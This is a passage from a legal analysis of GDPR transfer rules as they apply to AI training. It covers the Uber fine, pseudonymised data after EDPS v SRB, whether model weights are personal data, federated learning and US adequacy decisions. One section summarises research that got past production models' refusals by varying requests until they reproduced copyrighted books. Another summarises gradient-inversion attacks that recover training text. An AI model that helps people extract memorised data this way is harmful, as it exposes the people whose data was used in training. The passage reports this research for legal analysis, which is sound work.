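The authority looked at the legal arrangement instead. Alvarez and colleagues explain that the data reached the American servers because of an agreement between the drivers and Uber B.V., so Uber B.V. was the exporter and its parent was the importer. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), a summary of the decision, adds that the authority believed an exemption for joint controllers would undermine the GDPR's high level of protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the result unsurprising because authorities generally interpret "transfer" broadly.

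The authority's view seems more convincing than Uber's. The EDPB already treats a website operator as transmitting cookie data that it never handles, and if the physical route decided the matter, any corporate group could avoid Chapter V by having its app send data straight to a server abroad. Uber's objection does have some basis in the guidelines, under which a transfer depends on whether the exporter disclosed the data or made it available, because Uber B.V. never handled what a driver typed into the app.

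A US machine-learning company that signs up European consumers through an Irish subsidiary, while their prompts go directly to American servers, resembles Uber more than DeepSeek. Under the decision, sending the prompts of the consumer in the table to such a company would be a transfer, with the Irish subsidiary as exporter. Likewise, the insurer's contract with the Irish subsidiary does not prevent a transfer to the US parent if its transcripts go straight from Lyon to a server in Virginia.

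#### The exceptions and the fine

Uber also relied on the exceptions in Article 49, arguing that it needed to send the data to perform its contracts with drivers. The authority replied that the transfers were systematic and continuous, and that a contract does not make a transfer necessary if a less intrusive alternative is practicable. It doubted that Uber needed to centralise its processing in the United States and suspected that the real reason was efficiency. The same argument would probably fail for a machine-learning company that runs its models in one American data centre because that is cheaper.

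The maximum fine was about €1.4 billion, based on Uber's worldwide turnover. The EDPB's guidelines on fines set the starting amount for serious infringements at 20% to 100% of the maximum, so €290 million was near the bottom of that range. Uber contested the decision, and the appeal could take four years, according to Privacy International's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €290 million*. Gupta's (2024) directory entry, *Uber fined €290M over EU driver-data transfers*, still listed the fine as under appeal when Gupta last checked it in July 2026.

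### Should Chapter V apply if the GDPR already binds the importer?

Uber's more general defence was that Article 3 already bound its American parent to the whole GDPR, so Chapter V would only duplicate that protection. The Commission document about standard contractual clauses gave this view some support. The EDPB replies that the Commission's decision on the clauses determines when companies may use them and does not define a transfer. New clauses for importers already subject to the GDPR were still in preparation when the EDPB wrote.

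The main argument for applying both sets of rules is that a law does not work the same way everywhere. In the EU, independent authorities and courts enforce the GDPR. A company in a third country may have the same legal duties, but its own government can order it to break them, and a European regulator may be unable to collect a fine. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore regards Chapter V as compensating for the difficulty of enforcing the GDPR abroad. *The Long-Arm of the GDPR and its Inherent Weakness*, a critique of the EDPB's guidelines, traces the idea to *Schrems II*: extending a protective law to another country does not give people equivalent protection if the country's wider legal system distorts how that law works.

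This is as good a reason for applying Chapter V to DeepSeek, where the EDPB's guidelines exclude it, as for applying it to Uber's parent. Drechsler and Yakovleva criticise this inconsistency. If an exporter sends data to a foreign company subject to the GDPR, both the regulation's general rules and Chapter V protect the data, but if the individual sends the same data to the same company, only the general rules do. They also warn that multinational companies could reroute their data flows to exploit the difference, and that neither individuals nor authorities can easily see which route the data took.

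The Uber decision makes such rerouting harder for a group whose EU subsidiary signs the contracts. The group could still take the subsidiary out of the arrangement, but it would then risk losing the benefit of a single lead authority in the EU. That risk may deter it more than anything in Chapter V.

Drechsler and Yakovleva do not want simply to extend Chapter V to direct collection, because the EU might then be treating foreign companies less favourably than its own, contrary to its commitments under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. A French chatbot company can collect prompts on the basis of its legitimate interests. Its Californian competitor would need that basis and also a separate ground for the transfer, and legitimate interests are not an ordinary ground under Chapter V. Uber raised the same agreement in its defence. The Dutch authority rejected the argument on the ground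 that companies cannot rely on the agreement directly, which leaves the policy problem unresolved.

In a 2021 paper, the data protection scholar Christopher Kuner observed that the EU had not designed all of the GDPR for organisations outside its territory to apply directly. Binding a foreign company through Article 3 may therefore leave gaps, for example in how people exercise their rights against it. Drawing on this paper, Drechsler and Yakovleva propose that the EU compare what each GDPR duty achieves abroad with and without Chapter V, and then aim for equivalent protection on every route.

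That approach seems better than making everything depend on whether there is an exporter, but the EDPB could hardly adopt it through guidelines. Both Uber's data protection officer and the two researchers had asked the board to say more about foreign companies that come under the GDPR because of an establishment in the EU, but the final guidelines still give no example of such a company collecting data directly from individuals. Drechsler and Yakovleva think the legislator must settle how Article 3 and Chapter V fit together. The courts may have to do so first, since a Dutch court hearing Uber's appeal could refer the question to the EU Court of Justice.

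## Do pseudonymised training data and trained models still count as personal data?

All three conditions for a transfer apply only if the exporter is sending personal data. If the French insurer could remove everything in its transcripts that points to a customer, the GDPR would no longer cover them and the insurer could send them anywhere. If the numbers that make up a model are not personal data either, the insurer could also fine-tune a model in Lyon and send only the model abroad.

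### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Under Article 4(5) of the GDPR, pseudonymisation means processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the controller must keep separately and protect. The insurer might replace each name and policy number with a random code and keep the key, a table that matches codes to customers, on a computer in Lyon.

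Data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person. Under Recital 26, the regulation does not apply to anonymous data. To decide whether someone is identifiable under the recital's test, one must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or by another person, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology.

Conversations are hard to anonymise. Suppose a caller mentions that she is the only vet in her village and that a horse broke her wrist in March. Software that replaces names and numbers would keep both facts, and anyone from the village would know who she is. The insurer could delete such details too, but they are much of what the model is supposed to learn from.

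European authorities long assumed that pseudonymised data is personal data for everyone as long as someone holds the key. Mondaq's *Its nothing personal reassessing pseudonymised data and AI after EDPS v SRB* describes the 2025 judgment in that case as a departure from this assumption.

### EDPS v SRB

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular Español in June 2017. It then had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation, and invited them to comment. According to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025), the SRB passed pseudonymised comments to an outside adviser, Deloitte, but kept the key. Several people complained that nobody had told them about the disclosure.

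The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them. The EU's General Court annulled that finding in April 2023, but the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment on 4 September 2025. The case fell under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

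The Court first held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. The General Court had held that the EDPS should have examined the content, purpose and effect of the comments before reaching that conclusion.

On identifiability, the Court rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which could match them to names. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that they were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the people who wrote them. This includes identifying them by combining the comments with other information, so withholding the key is not always enough to make the data non-personal for the recipient.

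The SRB nevertheless lost on the duty to inform. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court assessed that duty from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection. The SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could work out who had written them.

So the same file can be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient. The relevant viewpoint seems to be that of the party that owes the duty in question.

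### An exporter that keeps the key

The judgment implies fairly directly that coded transcripts remain personal data for the insurer, which must tell customers who will receive them. The case was not about a third country, so the question of whether the insurer also needs a transfer tool under Chapter V remains open, and any answer is an inference.

Chapter V arguably does not apply when the recipient cannot identify anyone from the data. It exists to protect people after their data has been sent abroad, and such a recipient can hardly harm them. Some of the safeguards would also make little sense, since a US provider cannot answer a customer's request for her data if it does not know which transcripts are hers.

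The argument for applying Chapter V seems stronger. Its duties fall on the exporter, for whom the data is personal, just as the duty to inform fell on the SRB. The EDPB's advice on supplementary measures, though older than the judgment, also treats pseudonymisation as something an exporter adds to a transfer tool, which would be pointless if pseudonymised data fell outside Chapter V. Identifiability can also change, and Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* advises organisations to review periodically whether their measures still suffice. An insurer without a contract that forbids re-identification would have little recourse if the provider later found a way to identify people.

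Even on the more lenient reading, the insurer would have to show that the provider has no realistic means of identifying callers. That would be difficult if the key is stored in the provider's cloud, or if the provider can listen to the original recordings. Baker Botts adds that a recipient able to request the key may become a joint controller. The vet's transcript would fail this test even without the key or the recordings, because a search engine might be enough to find her.

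### The Digital Omnibus proposal

The European Commission has proposed adding a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus proposal, dated 19 November 2025 in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, would amend Article 4(1) to say that information is not personal data for an entity that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that entity merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The proposal would also let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain entities.

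The rule about later recipients goes further than the case law. In *Scania* (2023), a case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice held that data can be indirectly personal for a company that makes it available to someone with the means to identify people.

The Commission did not propose to amend Chapter V, but the new definition could still reduce what the chapter covers. A European company might hold coded browsing records without being able to tell whose they are. If it sold them to a foreign developer that could identify the people, the developer would receive personal data, but on a literal reading the seller would not have exported any. This is an inference from the wording, and a court might not accept it.

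The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion in February 2026. They wanted a definition to state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also thought the Commission should not use an implementing act to decide what counts as personal data, because the definition determines the law's scope. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

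Member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, soon removed both the new definition and the Commission's new power in a compromise text of 20 February 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed both removals. But the D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, the Netherlands and Poland, told the EU institutions that this was "not a good idea" and risked undermining the aim of simplification.

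Part of the Commission's idea returned in the Council's drafts as a new Article 29a, which moves the test of means "reasonably likely to be used" from the recitals into the operative text and asks the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation works. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that a June 2026 draft added a paragraph about passing pseudonymised data to a third party that can identify people, which is the situation in *Scania* and in the example of the browsing records. Tar, who saw the text of a further compromise, reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026) that by September it would have provided that pseudonymised data is not personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual, while leaving the general definition unchanged.

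The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the definition only appears unchanged, because the new pseudonymisation rules are meant to make training AI easier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole.

The Council and the European Parliament cannot begin negotiations until the Parliament has a position. In October, Rudl expected one in February 2027. But in December *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. Until the two institutions agree, the current definition of personal data applies, as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

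### Are model weights personal data?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns billions of numerical weights that it uses to predict the next token. No part of the file of weights is a record about the vet, but if someone gives the model the first half of a sentence from her transcript, it may produce the second half.

Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), that a large language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that single tokens carry no information about anyone, and that the weights record only statistical relationships between tokens. In its view, an output that is true of a real person might be a coincidence or a plausible guess, and extracting training data on purpose would often take disproportionate effort or illegal means.

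The authority drew three conclusions. Merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR. People can demand access or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. A developer's unlawful training of a model does not make it unlawful for somebody else to use it.

The EDPB took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024), which Ireland's Data Protection Commission had requested. It does not accept that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

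1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods; and
2. that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A model that many people can download therefore needs stronger protection than one that only a few employees can query. Developers have to document how they selected and cleaned the data, how they trained the model and how it withstood known attacks. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, the developer has failed its duty of accountability. The EDPB also regards some models as personal data by design, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice.

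The EDPB's test is more persuasive than Hamburg's argument about tokens. A compressed spreadsheet of patients is personal data because someone can open it, even though its individual bytes, like tokens, mean nothing. Hamburg's point about effort is better, and experiments can check it.

#### What researchers have extracted

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026). They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the model refused, they tried many small variations of the request until one worked, and then kept asking for more. They measured how much of the book each model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, but only after they varied the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and Grok 3 reproduced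 70.3% without any variations. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% before refusing to continue.

These results make it hard to maintain that weights never contain recoverable text, and the researchers needed only an ordinary customer's access. But copies of a famous novel, and quotations from it, appear all over the web, whereas a caller's transcript may appear in the training data only once. The study therefore shows that text can be recovered, but it doesn't estimate the risk to the vet.

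In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar and colleagues trained models in stages, adding or removing people's details, and checked at each stage which details they could extract. Adding some people's details increased the memorisation of other people's by as much as 7.5 times, and removing one person's details sometimes made another person's extractable. Some details that could not be extracted at first became extractable after later training on similar ones. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorised details.

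This is awkward for anyone who relies on the EDPB's test, because a provider that has shown its model is anonymous might have to show it again after fine-tuning.

Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics in reproducible form and were therefore copies. In the same month the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. Both courts had to consider what a model contains, but neither decided what counts as personal data.

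### A model trained in the EU and copied abroad

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its model in Lyon and then sends a copy to a US company. If the model passes the EDPB's test, no personal data leaves and Chapter V does not apply. If it fails, sending the copy would appear to be a transfer, since a controller has sent personal data to a separate company in a third country. This conclusion is an inference from the EDPB's three conditions and *Opinion 28/2024*, which is not about transfers. On Hamburg's view, there would be no transfer in either case.

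*EDPS v SRB* would probably not help the insurer here. An exporter of coded transcripts can keep the key at home, but anyone who receives a model's weights has everything needed to run an extraction attack.

Publishing the weights for anyone to download might fall outside Chapter V, if *Lindqvist* still holds and the host is in the EU. That would be strange if selling them to one American customer required a transfer tool. The developer would still need a legal basis for publishing personal data, which may be the greater obstacle.

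If the insurer instead keeps the model in Lyon and lets the US company query it, only the answers cross the border. A transfer would then occur only when an answer contains personal data, which the insurer could at least try to filter out.

### A model trained abroad on unlawfully transferred data

Bringing a model into the EU is not a transfer, because Chapter V covers only data leaving the EU. It is less clear whether an earlier breach affects later use of the model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* covers the effects of unlawful training, but mainly where the developer lacked a legal basis. Applying its answers to data that reached the developer through an unlawful transfer requires a small inference.

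If the model still contains personal data and the company that trained it also uses it, the authority has to decide case by case how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If a different company uses it, that company must first make an appropriate assessment of how the developer obtained the data. It should check, for example, whether an authority or a court has found an infringement. A French bank that licenses a model after a regulator has publicly condemned the developer's transfers would struggle to show that it had made an appropriate assessment.

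If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation and that the earlier breach should not affect that operation. Hamburg reaches the same result for every language model, so in practice the two disagree about how many models count as anonymous. On both views, the GDPR still applies to users' prompts and the model's answers.

A developer could therefore transfer data unlawfully, train a model on it, make the model anonymous and go on selling it in Europe. The data protection authority could still fine the exporter for the transfer. According to the EDPB, the authority could also order the erasure of the unlawfully processed data set or, if milder measures would not be enough, of the model itself.

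### Updates from federated learning

Federated learning is meant to avoid moving the training data. Suppose twenty European hospitals want to train a model together, and a US company coordinates them. The company sends each hospital the current model. Each hospital runs it on its own patients' records, which never leave the hospital, and calculates how every weight should change to reduce the model's errors. It sends this set of changes, called a gradient update, to the company. The company averages the hospitals' updates, adjusts the model and sends it back for another round.

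However, the updates are calculated from the records, and the calculation can sometimes be reversed. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han started with random data and adjusted it until the update it produced matched the real one. By then the random data had turned into the original images or text. In *DAGER* (2024), Petrov and colleagues used a more powerful method to recover whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from language models' updates.

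The coordinating company is well placed to carry out such an attack because it knows the model and receives each hospital's update. The attack becomes harder if a hospital trains on many records for many steps before sending an update. The EDPS warned in a 2025 briefing on federated learning that updates can leak information about the training data, so organisations cannot assume that the updates are anonymous.

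Whether sending an update to the United States is a transfer can only be inferred. If the company could realistically reconstruct patients' records from a single hospital's update, the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* suggests that the update is personal data for the company as well as for the hospital, and Chapter V would apply. The hospitals could reduce that risk with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the company see only the sum of all twenty updates. They could also add random noise to their updates, which would make the model somewhat less accurate. If they did both and tested the system against attempts to reconstruct records, they could reasonably argue that the company receives no personal data. That argument would be weaker if the company also supplied the software that runs inside the hospitals and could change what the software sends.

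## When does an adequacy decision allow the transfer?

If the French insurer's transcripts go to the provider's US parent, an adequacy decision is the simplest way to make the transfer lawful. But the EU Court of Justice has struck down two such decisions for the United States, and the third is under challenge.

### How the Commission adopts and reviews a decision

According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, the EDPB gives an opinion, member state representatives approve the text, and the Commission adopts it. Neither the EDPB's opinion nor the European Parliament's binds the Commission. The Parliament advised against the current decision on the United States, as Max Noll notes in Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), but the Commission adopted it.

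Article 45(2) requires the Commission to examine the country's laws and how they work in practice, including the rules on public authorities' access to data and whether people can enforce their rights there. The Commission must also consider whether an independent authority supervises data protection and what international commitments the country has made. The country's protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's, a standard the Court of Justice laid down in 2015. The country may use different means, provided that the protection is equal in substance.

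The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and follow developments between reviews. If protection is no longer adequate, it must suspend, amend or repeal the decision. Its reviews have tended to be favourable. In January 2024 it kept all eleven decisions that predated the GDPR, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission finds that EU personal data flows can continue*.

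A national data protection authority cannot disregard an adequacy decision that it thinks is wrong. It has to investigate complaints, but only the EU courts can declare the decision invalid, often after a national court has referred the question to the Court of Justice. Until then, the insurer can rely on the decision even if the CNIL has doubts about it.

### Which countries have a decision

By early 2026 the Commission had adopted adequacy decisions for Andorra, Argentina, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Israel, the Isle of Man, Japan, Jersey, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay, according to its press release *The EU and Brazil conclude agreements*. It had also adopted one for an international body, the European Patent Organisation. Brazil joined the list in January 2026, as Duball reported in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*.

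Some of these decisions are limited. Canada's covers only commercial organisations. The United Kingdom's now expires in 2031, after the Commission extended it, according to Digital Watch's *EU renews UK data adequacy decisions until 2031*. (The UK applies its own adequacy test to data leaving the country.) Kenya may be next to receive a decision. The November 2026 *Joint press statement* by the EU's justice commissioner and Kenya's data commissioner (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) reports progress towards a mutual arrangement, but the Commission had not adopted a decision by then.

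China is not on the list, and neither is India, where the insurer's support engineers work.

### Why the first two US decisions failed

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so the Commission has never found the whole country adequate. Instead, it has approved schemes in which individual companies promise to follow a set of privacy principles.

The first scheme was Safe Harbour, which the Commission approved in 2000. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much data American agencies obtained from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, then complained in Ireland about Facebook's transfers, and in 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision in *Schrems I*. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, says Safe Harbour failed because it offered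 little beyond companies' own promises and left the US government's surveillance powers unchanged.

Its replacement in 2016, Privacy Shield, had more detailed rules for companies and an "ombudsperson" in the US government to whom Europeans could complain about surveillance. The Court struck that decision down too, in *Schrems II*, in 2020. It found that US law still allowed disproportionate access to Europeans' data, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies. (The same judgment left standard contractual clauses available, on conditions.)

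Under both judgments, transfers to a US cloud provider lost their legal basis even if the provider had kept every promise, because it could not make promises on behalf of the US government.

### Section 702 and Executive Order 14086

Much of the dispute concerns section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad by compelling American service providers to hand them over. The statute's definition of a provider includes remote computing services, so agencies could in principle demand stored transcripts or prompts from a cloud machine-learning company. A federal court authorises the programme once a year but does not approve each target. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the programme collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners annually.

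Congress let section 702 expire in June 2026, but collection continued, as the law allows until the court's last authorisation ends. Providers must still comply. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. In November some senior Democrats wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. That requirement would mainly protect Americans whose messages turn up in the collected material, so it might change little for the insurer's customers.

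A permanent lapse would not end surveillance of Europeans either. Executive Order 12333, an older presidential order, lets agencies collect data abroad without a court's approval, although the order does not let them compel a company to help. Nash points out that the court in *Schrems II* mentioned this order only in passing.

President Biden issued Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 to answer the Court's objections. It requires US intelligence agencies to limit their collection of communications to what is necessary and proportionate. The order and a regulation issued by the Attorney General also created a way for Europeans to complain, as eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* explains. A woman in Lyon who suspects that an agency has her data can complain to the CNIL without having to prove the surveillance. An officer in the US intelligence service's central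 office investigates first, and the woman can then ask the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) to review the result.

The Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) is part of the executive branch, not the judiciary. Its judges come from outside the government, serve fixed terms, and can lose their posts only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. Their rulings bind the intelligence agencies, and they can order the deletion of unlawfully collected data. The complainant never sees the classified file. A special advocate argues her side, and the final reply does not reveal whether she was under surveillance.

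### The Data Privacy Framework

The European Commission's current decision, *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023), dates from 10 July 2023 and covers the members of the Data Privacy Framework (DPF). The DPF had more than 3,700 members by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

A company joins by self-certification: it publicly commits to the framework's principles, chooses an independent body to handle complaints, and applies to the US Department of Commerce, which checks the application and adds the company to a public list. The company must renew its certification every year. Joining is voluntary, but breaking the public commitment is a deceptive practice under US law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that does so. For that reason, organisations outside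 the jurisdiction of the FTC and the US Department of Transportation, such as most banks, cannot join.

The principles are similar to the GDPR but shorter. A participant must tell people what data it collects and why, keep the data secure, and let people see and correct it. People can opt out before a participant gives their data to another controller or uses it for a materially different purpose. For health information and other sensitive data, the participant needs their explicit consent before doing either.

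**Onward transfers.** A participant that passes data to another company needs a contract that limits what the data can be used for and requires the same level of protection. If the recipient works on the participant's behalf, the participant must also take reasonable steps to check what the recipient does with the data. The participant stays liable for that recipient's breaches unless it can prove that it was not responsible for the damage. A US provider can therefore send European data to a contractor in a country without an adequacy decision, without having to use the Commission's standard clauses.

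**Complaints about companies.** A person first complains to the company, then to the independent body the company has chosen, and can later seek binding arbitration. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Department of Commerce, told a conference that a company would have to ignore all of these before a complaint reached the FTC.

### Checking the insurer's provider

European exporters must check that their US provider holds a valid certification, as Cuatrecasas' *Adequacy decision* (2023) advises. If the transcripts go through Dublin, the Irish subsidiary is the exporter, but the insurer shares responsibility for the transfer and should also check the certification itself.

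1. **The company.** The insurer looks up the legal entity that will receive the transcripts and confirms that its certification is active. A familiar brand name is not enough, because the parent may belong to the framework while a company it recently bought, which runs the fine-tuning service, does not.
2. **The kind of data.** The public list shows whether a certification extends to human resources data. The transcripts also concern the employees who took the calls, so the insurer should ask the provider how it classifies their data.
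3. **The service.** Each entry refers to a privacy policy. The insurer checks that the policy applies to files from business customers, since some policies cover only visitors to the provider's website.
4. **Sensitive details.** Callers talk about their health. A participant must treat data as sensitive if the sender identifies it as such, so the insurer should label the transcripts before they leave.
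5. **The other recipients.** If the US parent gives its Indian affiliate access to the files, the framework's rules on onward transfers apply. If the Indian engineers open files on the Irish subsidiary's servers, the data never passes through the United States, and the Irish subsidiary needs another transfer tool for India.

The fifth check is easy to miss because the same engineer may open the same transcript in both cases. The rules that apply depend only on where the server is and which company grants access.

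A provider that passes all these checks can receive the transcripts and use them for fine-tuning as the insurer instructs, but passing them does not entitle it to train its own models on the transcripts. Certifications last a year, so the insurer should repeat the first check annually.

### The General Court's judgment in Latombe

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He also sits on the CNIL's board, but sued in a personal capacity. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. According to Nash, Latombe made three main arguments.

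Latombe first argued that the DPRC was not an independent tribunal. The Attorney General appoints its judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which also belongs to the executive branch. The court replied that the PCLOB's membership had to be bipartisan and could not include serving members of the government. It also relied on the judges' qualifications, their protection from dismissal and the binding force of their decisions.

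His second argument was that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation from a judge or another independent body. The court held that *Schrems II* did not require prior authorisation and that later review by the DPRC was enough.

The third concerned automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them, and US law has no general equivalent. The court answered that the GDPR often still binds the company making such a decision, and that American laws on credit, employment, housing and insurance cover many of the other cases. It accepted that some cases fell outside both, but considered them too few to make US protection inadequate. That conclusion may become harder to defend if companies let models make more kinds of decisions.

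The judgment gives the DPF less security than the result suggests, because the court considered only the situation in July 2023. The court relied on the PCLOB's bipartisan membership, but by the time it ruled, President Trump had dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without the quorum it needed to function. Allioui (2025) adds in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that the Court of Justice has previously taken later circumstances into account when assessing an adequacy decision.

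#### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) gives four grounds:

1. The General Court was wrong to find that the rules for appointing and dismissing DPRC judges leave them sufficiently independent.
2. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a tribunal "previously established by law". The General Court should have considered what kind of legal text created the DPRC, and not only the safeguards in that text.
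3. Bulk collection needs prior authorisation, and the General Court misread *Schrems II* and other European judgments on surveillance.
4. The President can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk, which is incompatible with European human rights law.

The second ground may be the hardest to answer, because a president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress. Nash notes that Trump revoked more than 80 orders on the first day of his second term, although Executive Order 14086 was not among them. The argument for the General Court's approach is that essential equivalence concerns substance, so a regulation with proper guarantees should count for as much as a statute.

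On the third ground, Allioui observes that the General Court followed the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments more freedom in intelligence work, and treated the Court of Justice's stricter case law as irrelevant. The Court of Justice may be less willing to disregard its own judgments. It could also avoid all four questions by holding that Latombe had no standing to sue, an issue the General Court did not decide.

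### Trump v. Slaughter

None of Latombe's grounds concerns the FTC, whose independence became an issue only later. US law allowed the President to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without such a reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the removal by six votes to three, overturning a precedent from 1935. It held that the FTC exercises executive power and that the President must therefore be able to control it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

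Schrems's organisation noyb called on the Commission the same day to withdraw the adequacy decision. Noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the EU's treaties and its Charter require an independent authority to supervise data protection, so a country with essentially equivalent protection must have one too. By noyb's count, the decision relies on the FTC 259 times.

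The EDPB was more cautious. Its chair, Talus (2026), wrote to the Commission on 31 July in a letter titled *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*. Talus pointed out that independent supervision is a key element of an adequacy assessment under Article 45(2)(b), and that the 2023 decision expressly mentions the limits on removing FTC commissioners. Talus asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the decision, but did not ask it to withdraw the decision.

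#### Does adequacy require an independent FTC?

Noll concludes that a foreign country's data protection can be adequate only if its supervisory authority is independent. In a 2010 case against Germany, the Court of Justice held that data protection authorities must be free from political influence even when they supervise only private companies. That judgment does not apply directly to foreign authorities, but Noll reads Article 45(2)(b) in its light. The Commission could reply that the article only requires it to take independent supervision into account. This would give it some discretion, though the argument would be awkward after an adequacy decision that relied on that independence.

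Noll also proposes, as a remedy, an executive order protecting the part of the FTC that handles European data, much as Executive Order 14086 protects the DPRC. Noll does not expect this to happen, and such an order would make the commercial side of the framework as easy to revoke as the surveillance side.

Officials from both governments defended the framework in November 2026, at the conference Duball attended. Greenstein saw no "practical impact", because the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments and was still required to. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said its assessment was still under way, but that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework and did not affect the other transfer tools.

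Greenstein's reply does not answer the objection. The FTC could already enforce companies' commitments before the ruling, but a president can now dismiss commissioners who use that power against a favoured company. Klingvall's distinction helps work out what would happen if the decision fell, but it does not make the decision any safer. BBB National Programs' *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* more persuasively suggests that a fresh assessment could give the framework a better evidentiary basis, though that would depend on the Commission finding good evidence.

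#### Does the ruling also undermine the DPRC?

According to noyb, the DPRC's independence is no more secure than the FTC's, because it depends on an executive order that Trump can change at any time. Christakis, Propp and Swire disagree in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They argued in 2022 that a body of this kind could satisfy EU law, so they are defending a design they helped to promote.

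They mainly argue that the Supreme Court limited what Congress can impose on a president. The DPRC's safeguards come from the executive, which must obey its own regulations while they remain in force under older cases that the ruling left intact. They add that the Supreme Court expressly did not decide the position of specialised judges outside the ordinary federal courts. It also preserved earlier cases that allow lower-ranking officers some protection from dismissal, and they consider DPRC judges to be such officers.

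This seems right about what the Supreme Court decided, but it does not remove noyb's more general worry, because a president can still repeal a rule he is bound to follow. The case of the dismissed PCLOB members is an early test. According to Verfassungsblog, they argue that their removal violated Executive Order 14086 itself, and their case is before a US appeals court. If they lose, it will be harder to persuade the Court of Justice that a president's promises to limit his own power are a reliable safeguard.

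#### The case Schrems is planning

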